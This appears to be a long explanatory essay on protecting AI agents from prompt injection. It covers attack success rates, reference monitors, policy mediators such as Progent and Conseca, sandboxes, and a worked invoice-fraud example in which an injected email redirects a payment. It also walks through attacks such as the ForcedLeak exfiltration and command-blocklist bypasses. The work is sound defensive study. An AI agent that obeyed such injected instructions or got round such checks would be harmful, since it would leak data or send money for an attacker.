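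Safeguards around the model can improve quickly too. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 7.6% of the time with the original safeguards. New classifiers and a better response to what they flagged reduced the rate to 1.4%. Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

Opus 5 achieved its perfect browser score with a system Anthropic calls auto mode, which combines probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous outgoing tool calls. The same safeguards cut the attack success rate from 29.7% to zero for Claude Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not report how much each part contributed in the browser. In its coding tests, where it did report results for the probes alone, they cut the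 success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5 but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5. The check on outgoing calls may therefore account for part of the browser result, so that result is weak evidence for relying on detection alone.

Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, since one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. If so, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. The layers are least likely to fail independently when an attack imitates routine work. A fraudulent invoice can look like a real one, and the resulting payment like any other payment to a supplier, so both layers could miss the attack for the same reason.

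### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker can send a second email when the first one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This grows quickly. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

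We can check the formula against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that very strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the reported rate, and 99% for a hundred, far above it.

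The formula fails because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and if fifty attempts have failed in one scenario, it is probably one of the harder ones. Suppose that 63% of scenarios can be broken, with a 7.5% chance on each attempt, and that the rest never break. The average success rate would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit as well, including some in which the hardest scenarios break after thousands of attempts.

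Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show this clustering directly, because they give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and without safeguards.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
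|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The other 13 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, which is better than the independence formula would suggest. But in the 11 browser scenarios where any attack succeeded, about 43% of attempts did, more than ten times the 3.70% average for the whole browser test. That average would understate the risk to a company whose invoice task resembles one of those 11, and the company has no easy way of knowing in advance whether it does.

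Clustering also doesn't change the expected number of victims when one attack reaches many agents. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If a million agents read such a page and the attack works on 0.2% of them, the attacker can expect about 2,000 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Most attacks on the web are weaker than those in Gray Swan's test, so a typical page would compromise fewer agents.

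### What a robustness figure covers

A published success rate measures how well a particular attacker did. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks came from a contest against other models, and nobody had tailored them to Opus 5. In the coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with a program that had trained against earlier models on the same scenarios. The computer-use attacker, by contrast, optimised directly against the test cases. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders to attack Opus 5. Nasr and colleagues raised success rates so much by adapting their attacks that results from attacks developed against other models are best read as a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

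Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant. On Gray Swan's test, Luna was the least resistant, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI tested GPT-6 with GPT-Red, the same method that supplied the model's adversarial training, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker better than it resists others.

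Developers also report different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The card gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gives attack success rates, where lower is better. Comparing two models requires tests with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards. Even Gray Swan's comparison is slightly uneven, since Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other developers' models through public services that may have had some.

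Results don't transfer reliably from one kind of task to another. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in Anthropic's browser test, where 0.93% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 29.7% against Mythos 5. In computer use, the order reversed, with 2.25% for Sonnet 5 and 0.82% for Mythos 5. Results for an older model, Opus 4.6, varied even more. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while on a graphical interface attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards reduced the last figure only to 57.1%. A company therefore needs results for the kind of agent it plans to run, and it should have someone attack its own configuration before relying on those results.

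A score of zero also does not rule out failures. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a system that fails in up to 2.3% of real situations. The scenarios were not a random sample, so the true limit could be higher for a company whose work is quite different from them. The calculation also doesn't cover attack techniques invented after the test.

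For the invoice assistant, the largest gap in the tests is what they count as an attack. Gray Swan's scenarios include unwanted financial transactions, but Anthropic defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. That definition leaves out a false statement like the one about account B. A well-trained model may be wary when a supplier's bank details suddenly change, but a score for resisting injected commands doesn't show how often it would be wary, or whether it would still pay the 4,200 euros.

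## Placing a check that every action must pass

With filters and training, a model that has read the attacker's email still decides whether to make a payment. Mediation moves that decision to ordinary code outside the model. This code, called the mediator, applies a set of rules called its policy. More than fifty years ago, security engineers worked out what such a check needs, for computers whose users could not all trust one another.

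### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences kept outsiders away, but did little about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what the user or program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

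- It is always invoked, so no program can reach anything without passing the check.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Testing alone could not replace the third requirement. Teams of testers had broken into every system they were known to have attacked, and Anderson pointed out that if they had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system limited each program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check when the operating system did work for a user. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor didn't help, because nobody could fully verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

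An agent that has read a stranger's email is in a similar position to the malicious user, because it has a legitimate account and an outsider may be directing it. A rule in its prompt, such as "never pay a new account without asking", is no substitute for a reference monitor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules in a prompt meet none of the three requirements. The model may fail to apply the rule, injected text can lead it to make an exception, and nobody can check how it will behave in every case.

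The information a check relies on needs protection too. Li and colleagues found that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, accepted a forged entry in a saved session's record as a message from the user when they resumed the session. A mediator that searched such a record for the user's consent to a payment would also accept a forged entry.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that engineers still use. One of them, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object. It also means reusing the results of earlier checks with caution, because a supplier the company approved last month may no longer be on its list. Another, least privilege, means giving each program only the powers its job requires, so an assistant that only summarises invoices gets no payment tool.

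The principle of refusal by default, also called fail-safe defaults, is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. This makes mistakes safer, because an action missing from the list fails and someone soon complains, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden actions lets an attack succeed, perhaps without anyone noticing. Gaps in lists of forbidden actions are common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands found on GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and software tested them in an isolated environment. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

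### Asking whether the effect is allowed

A mediator has to determine whether an effect is allowed, which is often much easier than determining whether a text is malicious, as a filter must. For example, it can use the supplier records to decide whether the payment to account B is allowed, without reading the email.

An attacker who fully controls the model's output can choose which tool calls it proposes, but only calls the policy allows will run. The company can therefore work out the most an attacker could achieve without predicting how the model will respond to an injection. The policy may still allow harmful actions. If it allows any payment to an account on file, for example, a dishonest supplier can get the assistant to pay an invoice for goods that never arrived.

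The mediator can easily lose this independence from the model. Suppose the payment tool has a field where the model records that the user has confirmed the new account. If the mediator relies on that field, the attacker only has to get the model to fill it in. Using a second model as the mediator creates a similar weakness if it reads the agent's explanations. Li and colleagues found a model-based permission monitor that received text the agent controlled.

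Refusals also give the company evidence of an attack. David C advises logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the mediator holds three payments to unknown accounts in one morning, staff have a reason to look at the inbox, even though no money has left.

### Where the check can sit

A company can put the check inside the function that carries out a tool call, or in a proxy, a program that receives all tool calls and passes on only the permitted ones. It can also use a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and connections a program can access, or control traffic where it leaves the machine or network.

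| Place | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool function | The exact arguments and the company's own records | The same effect produced through another tool |
| Proxy between agent and tools | The name and arguments of every tool call | What a tool does once it is running, and any action that avoids the proxy |
| Operating-system sandbox | The files and connections that programs actually use, including those a script opens | What the data means, such as whose account a payment names |
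| Network exit | The destination of every outgoing connection | Damage on the machine itself and, usually, the content of encrypted traffic |

The payment tool is a good place to compare an account number with the supplier records, but a check there protects only that tool. Li and colleagues tested coding agents whose permission checks were built into individual tools. When the file-writing tool blocked a change to a file, the agent could make the same change with a shell command, which passes text to the operating system to run.

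A proxy applies one policy to every tool. Developers can also add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent, as Narisetty and colleagues note of one such system, Progent. But the proxy can check only the arguments that the model wrote. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a check on the tool call, which uses the file path as the model gave it, with a sandbox, which works with the file that the path finally leads to. If a harmless-looking name links to a protected file, only the sandbox's restriction applies to the protected file.

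These checks work best together. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a coding agent that compares each tool call with a policy, gets approval, and then runs the tool in a sandbox. By default, the sandbox allows only reading. A user can let the agent write to the project's folder, and must explicitly choose unrestricted access.

All four arrangements fail if the agent can obtain a credential, such as the key that authorises payments at the bank. Any program with the key can contact the bank directly, without running the check in the payment tool. The mediator should therefore keep the key and add it to a request only after allowing the payment. The model can then request a payment but can't make one itself. It also can't be tricked into revealing the key, as some of the security-testing agents described earlier were, because it has never read it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering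 Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the general point that the possible damage depends on an agent's effective capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them.

### Why a shell defeats rules about tools

If a policy forbids the tool that deletes files but permits the tool that runs shell commands, the agent can still delete a file with a shell command, and a check that reads only tool names will allow it. A shell can start almost any program, so permitting it amounts to permitting almost everything the agent's account can do.

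Checking the text of each command gives some protection. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that compares each command with forbidden patterns. The demonstration version blocks `rm` and `rmdir`, the usual commands for deleting files and folders, but a short Python program can delete a file without using either. According to the page, a determined agent could also avoid the filter by calling the operating system directly, whereas a sandbox in the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies its restrictions however a program makes its request.

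Anderson described this difference in 1972. Engineers at the time could build a secure system for looking up records if users had only the lookup functions, but they could not secure a machine that let users write and run their own programs. A payment tool with fields for payee and amount is like the lookup system, while a shell lets the agent write programs. The invoice assistant doesn't need a shell, so it shouldn't have one.

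Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested checks on agents that act only through a shell. Their October 2026 benchmark has 40 programming and administration tasks, in which the agent can run one shell command per turn. They adapted two known designs, Progent and CaMeL. Progent compares each tool call with rules that grant only the privileges a task needs. CaMeL plans from the user's request alone and tracks where each piece of data came from. Both rely on structured tool calls, so the team wrote simplified versions for shell commands. One split each command into parts and compared them with a list of permissions drawn from the task. The other restricted where commands could send data, under a policy that nothing the agent read later could change.

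The team ran both versions with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence intervals for attack success with and without the defence overlapped. In the tenth, the Progent version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded more often with the defence (27.1%) than without it (6.5%). The Progent version also reduced the task completion rate by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the team measured it.

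The way the team counted attacks may be part of the explanation. A language model marked a run as compromised if the injected text had influenced what the agent did or decided, even if the attempt failed. Blocking an attack's final effect could therefore leave the count unchanged. The attacks in this part of the study would also have been hard to distinguish from legitimate work. None involved stealing data, and several asked for small edits, such as lowering a version number in a project file, that an agent allowed to edit the project for its user could also make for an attacker.

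Nguyen and colleagues say their conclusion applies only to their own shell-level adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, was the only added defence that clearly helped. Its smaller version reduced attack success by 55%, and its larger version by 74%. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had beaten that type of training with adaptive attacks.

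Progent did much better when it had structured tool calls to check. Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open-weight model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tools. Attack success, counted only when the agent carried out the attacker's goal, fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack aimed at Progent itself succeeded 2.6% of the time. The agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks, 27.1% instead of 45.2%. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures, so the shell can't account for the whole gap. But in AgentDojo, sending money is a separate tool with a named recipient, so a rule can check both the action and the recipient.

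### Checking what leaves

No attack got past a much simpler check in an April 2026 study. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system message. An attacking model tried to extract them through ordinary conversation, sending ten messages per round and rewriting the most successful ones for the next. These were direct injections, and the chatbot had no tools.

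Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed within 300 rounds, and a filter on incoming messages lasted only 39. The exception was a check in ordinary application code that withheld any reply containing text from the system message. The team reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks with this check in place. Without it, all the other defences combined let fragments of secrets leak in 0.5% of attacks, but never a whole secret.

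The check's task was unusually easy because it had a list of every secret in advance and secrets could leak only through the reply. It could recognise only exact copies. The team's scoring also relied on exact matches, so a reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the check without counting as a leak. The study therefore shows that the check stopped verbatim copies, and Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded ones could evade it. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They advise keeping secrets out of prompts altogether.

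Some agents have to read secrets, for example when a coding agent needs a configuration file that contains a password. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for the problem of letting a program use data while preventing it from releasing them. Singh and Srinivasa studied a case in which the agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and the injected text was an instruction to send the secret to the same service.

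A sandbox with no network access prevented all harm in the main tests, but it also blocked every honest upload. Only 6 of 8 honest runs succeeded in a pilot, and 12 of 24 in a larger set. The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox that sent requests to the approved service on the agent's behalf. This let the reports through again, but it also let the secrets through. They conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that approving an address does not settle what the agent may send there.

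They next refused any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. This check allowed all the honest uploads, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test, encoded secrets also got through. Specifying what the report should contain and refusing anything else worked better. At first this blocked the attacks but also rejected honest reports with slightly different formatting. Once the check ignored such differences, it accepted both honest reports and rejected both attacks. These were very small tests with a single model, but they support refusing by default, because it is easier to list the few forms a status report can take than to anticipate every form a secret could take.

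### A scanning agent on a disposable machine

Agents that scan for security holes often need a shell, so the checks on them have to work at the level of the machine and its network. Suppose a company wants an agent to examine two of its own servers, at the addresses 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.11. It could set up each scan like this:

1. Software starts a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can delete afterwards. The machine contains scanning tools, and no passwords, keys or company files.
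2. The agent's loop runs somewhere else, together with the key for its language model. It sends commands to the virtual machine and receives their output, so no command can read the key.
3. A firewall outside the virtual machine allows connections to the two addresses and refuses all others. It also blocks name lookups, because a program can hide data in the name it asks about.
4. At the end, software copies out the findings as plain text and deletes the machine.

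Suppose that an intruder controls one of the servers and tricks the agent into running a hostile program, as researchers nearly did to the security-testing agent CAI. The program takes over the virtual machine but finds no credentials there. The firewall stops it from contacting the company's mail system or a computer the intruder owns elsewhere, regardless of what the agent has been tricked into doing.

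This arrangement comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements. All traffic has to pass through the firewall, and the agent can't change the firewall's settings from inside the virtual machine. The policy is easy to check because it just allows two addresses and refuses all others. But the software that enforces it is far larger, and a flaw in the virtual machine or the firewall could let the intruder out.

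The hostile program can still send the intruder everything on the virtual machine, including what the agent has learned about the other server. Using a separate virtual machine for each server keeps the program from reaching those findings. The program can also falsify the findings on its own machine, so any person or agent reading them should treat them as untrusted content. A firewall rule won't stop the agent from overloading a server it may contact. If one of the servers forwards traffic into the company's network, the agent may also be able to reach other machines through it, so the company has to look for such routes before it puts an address on the list.

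A list of addresses helps the invoice assistant less, because orders to pay account A and account B both go to the company's own bank. A useful rule has to check the payee.

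## Writing the rules for each tool call

A typical rule in a mediator's policy consists of a tool's name, conditions on the call's arguments, and a verdict, which is to allow the call, block it, or ask a person. For example, a rule could allow the office assistant to send an email if every recipient has a company email address. If no rule covers a call, the mediator blocks it by default.

These rules work only if ordinary code can read the arguments. According to an O'Reilly article on agent security, if an agent writes "please approve the Acme invoice", only another language model can turn that sentence into something to check, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. A payment tool should therefore have separate fields for the supplier, the account and the amount.

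### A policy for paying invoices

The company in the example sets three limits. The payee's account must be the one on its supplier register, each payment may be at most 5,000 euros, and each day's payments may total at most 10,000 euros. In pseudocode, the policy is:

```
on pay_invoice(supplier, account, amount):
    if supplier is not on the register:          block
    if amount <= 0 or amount > 5000:             block
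    if paid_today + amount > 10000:              block
    if account != register[supplier].account:    ask
    otherwise:                                   allow

on any call that no rule covers:                 block
```

The mediator works down the list and stops at the first verdict. Here "ask" puts the payment on hold while accounts staff phone the supplier on a number they already have. Nobody can send money to an unregistered account just by clicking "approve". If the change is genuine, the staff update the register and the mediator runs the whole check again.

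Suppose the attacker's email succeeds in making the model request a payment of 4,200 euros to account B. The company has already paid 3,000 euros that day. The supplier is on the register, the amount is below 5,000 euros, and the day's total would be 7,200 euros, so the payment passes the first three checks. But the register lists account A for that supplier, so the mediator holds the payment.

The rule for the payment tool has to check the account number, because a genuine payment and a fraudulent one can differ only in that argument. A policy that allowed every call to the tool would let the 4,200 euros go to account B, and one that forbade the tool would stop the assistant from paying any invoices, which is the job the employee gave it.

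The agent must not be able to alter the register or the running total. The mediator should check the total and record the payment in one step. Otherwise, two payments that arrive at the same time could each pass the check but together exceed the limit. The test for amounts of zero or less prevents a negative payment from lowering the total.

The company could instead remove the account field and have the tool look up the account itself. No email could then redirect a payment. But the assistant would send the genuine supplier 4,200 euros that the company may not owe, and staff would get no warning that someone had tried to change the account. Neither design checks whether the company owes the money. That check would require matching each invoice to an order, and without it, the daily limit caps the loss.

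### Progent's rules and their order

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a pattern, or combine several tests. When a call is refused, the rule can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

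For one supplier, number 17 on the register, part of the invoice policy would look roughly like this:

```
forbid pay_invoice when supplier == 17 and account != "A"
    fallback: ask the user
allow pay_invoice when supplier == 17 and account == "A"
                   and amount <= 5000
```

Progent checks each call in a fixed order:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent wants to use.
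2. It tests the forbid rules. If the conditions of one are met, it refuses the call and runs that rule's fallback.
3. It tests the allow rules. If the conditions of one are met, the call goes ahead.
4. If no rule has applied, it refuses the call.

Forbid rules take precedence, so a careless allow rule cannot override them. But if no forbid rule applies, a single matching allow rule is enough to permit a call. If the company wrote only allow rules, one that permitted every payment under 5,000 euros would make a narrower rule for account A pointless.

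A company can also write general rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first and uses the current task's rules only if the general ones don't decide the call. A general rule against deleting files therefore applies whatever the task. But if a general rule allows all small payments, Progent never applies a stricter task rule to them.

Progent's conditions can refer only to the arguments of the current call, so someone has to copy account A from the register into the rule. No rule can check the daily total, which depends on earlier payments. The company would have to build that check into the payment tool.

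### Writing a policy for each task

People can write good rules for an assistant with a few regular duties, and a stranger's email cannot change those rules. But the same rules have to suit every request. If the assistant sometimes writes to customers, the rules must allow that even when the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox, and an injection could exploit this. People writing rules for a general assistant also cannot anticipate every request it will get.

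In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust. The model does not read emails or web pages. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on the agent, which may read anything.

In one example, the user asks the agent to go through unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The resulting policy lets the agent send mail only from the user's own account, to addresses at the company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting mail. Each rule comes with a reason in plain language, so a person can check it.

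The recipient rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", so an attacker could satisfy it with a longer domain name that begins with "work.com". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that simpler conditions could replace such patterns.

Conseca's developers tested it on 20 file and email tasks, using an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The developers also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca prevented this in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

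That exception points to the method's main limitation. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email says, the model has to write the policy without reading the email, so it cannot base the rules on its contents. In the invoice example, the model could read the supplier register, which only accounts staff can edit, and write a rule listing every supplier's account. But it could not limit the rule to suppliers that had sent invoices that day, so the rule would have to allow payments to all of them.

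Developers also have to be careful about what they trust. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, for example, but a stranger can choose the name of an attachment that the user later saves. Like Progent, Conseca checks each action separately, but Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email may be harmless while flooding an inbox is not.

### Changing the rules during a task

Progent also has a model write the first policy from the user's request, but the model can revise the policy as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes rules that allow the post.

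This makes the agent more useful, but the model that writes the rules now reads untrusted content. An attacker can target the policy as well as the agent, for example with an email claiming that the task requires payments to account B. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions.

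Progent's safeguard is to treat an update that adds permissions differently from one that only removes them. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, then a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing of *P* when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If no such call exists, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. For example, adding account B to the list of allowed payees would be an expansion.

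The approver can be a person, or a setting that either accepts all expansions or rejects them all. If the setting accepts them all, the solver still identifies the attacker's change, but nothing stops it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have few to review but would still have to recognise a bad one.

The safeguard doesn't help if the first policy is too broad. The request to pay today's invoices names no accounts, so the model might begin by allowing payments to any account. After reading the attacker's email, it could tighten the rule to allow payments only to account B. Progent would apply this change automatically because it narrows the policy. To avoid this problem, the company itself can write a general rule that compares accounts with the register, and let a model write rules only for less dangerous actions.

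### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In its developers' 2025 tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. The developers automatically accepted every expansion of the policy in these tests, to represent a careless user. When the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues independently retested Progent and also found a large reduction.

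A defence that only chose which tools to make available for each task stopped fewer attacks than Progent and prevented more legitimate work. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions were very similar to those of the tools the task needed. The AgentDojo tests left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Progent is not designed to stop such attacks, because a rule that lets an agent choose a hotel may allow the attacker's choice too.

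Many AgentDojo tasks are easy to write rules for in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, and they built a benchmark of 60 tasks that do. In some, a bank will not make a payment until the agent enters a code it has been emailed, so the agent has to open the inbox even if the user never mentioned email.

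Progent still stopped most attacks on AgentDyn, but it also prevented the agents from completing most of their tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

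With Progent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more than three-quarters of the tasks it could otherwise complete, although it already resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Those attacks followed a well-known template that Li and colleagues think newer models have probably been trained on, so a skilled attacker would get more attacks past the model for Progent to block.

Li and colleagues explain that Progent has trouble giving the agent the right permissions when there are many tools. Its errors accumulate over a long task until Progent blocks almost every useful tool. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user's request specifies. The request leaves open which action to take in 12 tasks, leaves an argument open in 30, and fully specifies only 18. The AgentDyn agents also had instructions not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how many more tasks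 they could have completed by asking.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested rules in a more realistic setting. They ran OpenClaw, a personal agent, on a real machine with working email, chat, web access and a cryptocurrency wallet. Without the added defence, the success rate of their 169 attacks ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every attack through a group chat succeeded with all five models. OpenClaw had added messages from other group members to the conversation as user messages, which helps explain why the models followed them.

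Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a mediator that could allow a call, block it or send it to a person for review. If several rules applied, the mediator followed the strictest. They used a standard set of rules and wrote seven more, which covered resources such as the wallet, email and firewall settings. With this defence, the attack success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the mediator sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

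This is far less disruption than Progent caused on AgentDyn, but the two results measure different things. Zhao and colleagues counted interrupted calls, and a single interruption can make a whole task fail. Their mediator also allowed calls by default unless a rule flagged them, which helps explain why it interrupted so few. The team wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the defence with only one model, and they do not claim that it would protect agents in general. The zero also depends on counting attacks sent for review as stopped, though a careless reviewer might have approved them.

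The invoice assistant can have strict rules that block little of its useful work, because it has few tools and its payments follow a regular pattern. For a more general agent, a company could allow reading by default and require a specific rule for each kind of change or disclosure. Shi and colleagues took a similar approach on AgentDojo, with general rules that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. Fetching a web page can disclose data, so it would still need its own rule.

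### When a rule goes out of date

A rule can become unsafe without anyone changing it. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes an attacker who placed an injection in a form that companies use to collect sales enquiries from their websites. When an employee later asked an AI agent about the enquiry, the agent also followed the hidden instructions, which led it to put customer data into the web address of an image. Loading the image would send the data to whoever controlled the address.

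A Salesforce rule that let the page load content only from listed domains should have prevented this. But one domain on the list had expired and was available to buy, according to Noma's account, which Salesforce Ben quotes. O'Reilly reports that the researchers registered it for about five dollars. The rule, applied as written, then allowed data to go to a domain that Salesforce no longer controlled.

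Salesforce recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. That list also needs maintenance, so a company can give each entry an owner and an expiry date, and have software remove any entry the owner does not renew. An owner who forgets to renew an entry would then only block legitimate calls. Software can also warn the owner before a listed domain's registration expires.

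The supplier register can go out of date in the same way. It may still list a supplier that the company stopped using two years ago, and a payment to that supplier's old account would pass the check even if someone else now controlled the account. The company could mark suppliers as inactive after a year without an order, and have the mediator hold any payment to them until accounts staff reconfirm the details.

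## Separating the part that plans from the part that reads

The payment policy limits what the assistant can do after an email has misled its model. A company can also build the assistant so that the model choosing the tool calls never reads the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, because an answer can contain text that misleads another agent or a link that leaks data.

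Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their six designs deliberately limit what an agent can do.

### Six designs and what they give up

An **action selector** uses the model only to translate a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and never shows the model the results. This suits a customer-service chatbot that fetches a link to the customer's last order or directs the customer to the password settings. The chatbot can't discuss what an action returned or handle a request its developers didn't foresee.

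In **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and software then carries them out. This suits requests with predictable steps, such as emailing today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar could alter the text of that email, but it couldn't add a call or change the recipient. However, the agent can't change the plan when it finds something unexpected.

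**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If an agent is asked to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model decides whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can trick its model into including it, but can't affect the decisions about other files. This design prevents the agent from comparing documents or following a story across several of them.

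The **dual-model pattern** gives tools to a planner that never reads untrusted content, and leaves that reading to a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner can't respond to anything in the content, so the pattern suits email and booking assistants, where the user's request usually determines the steps.

In **code-then-execute**, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models. This suits tasks with many steps. The agent can't rewrite the program if a result differs from what the planner expected.

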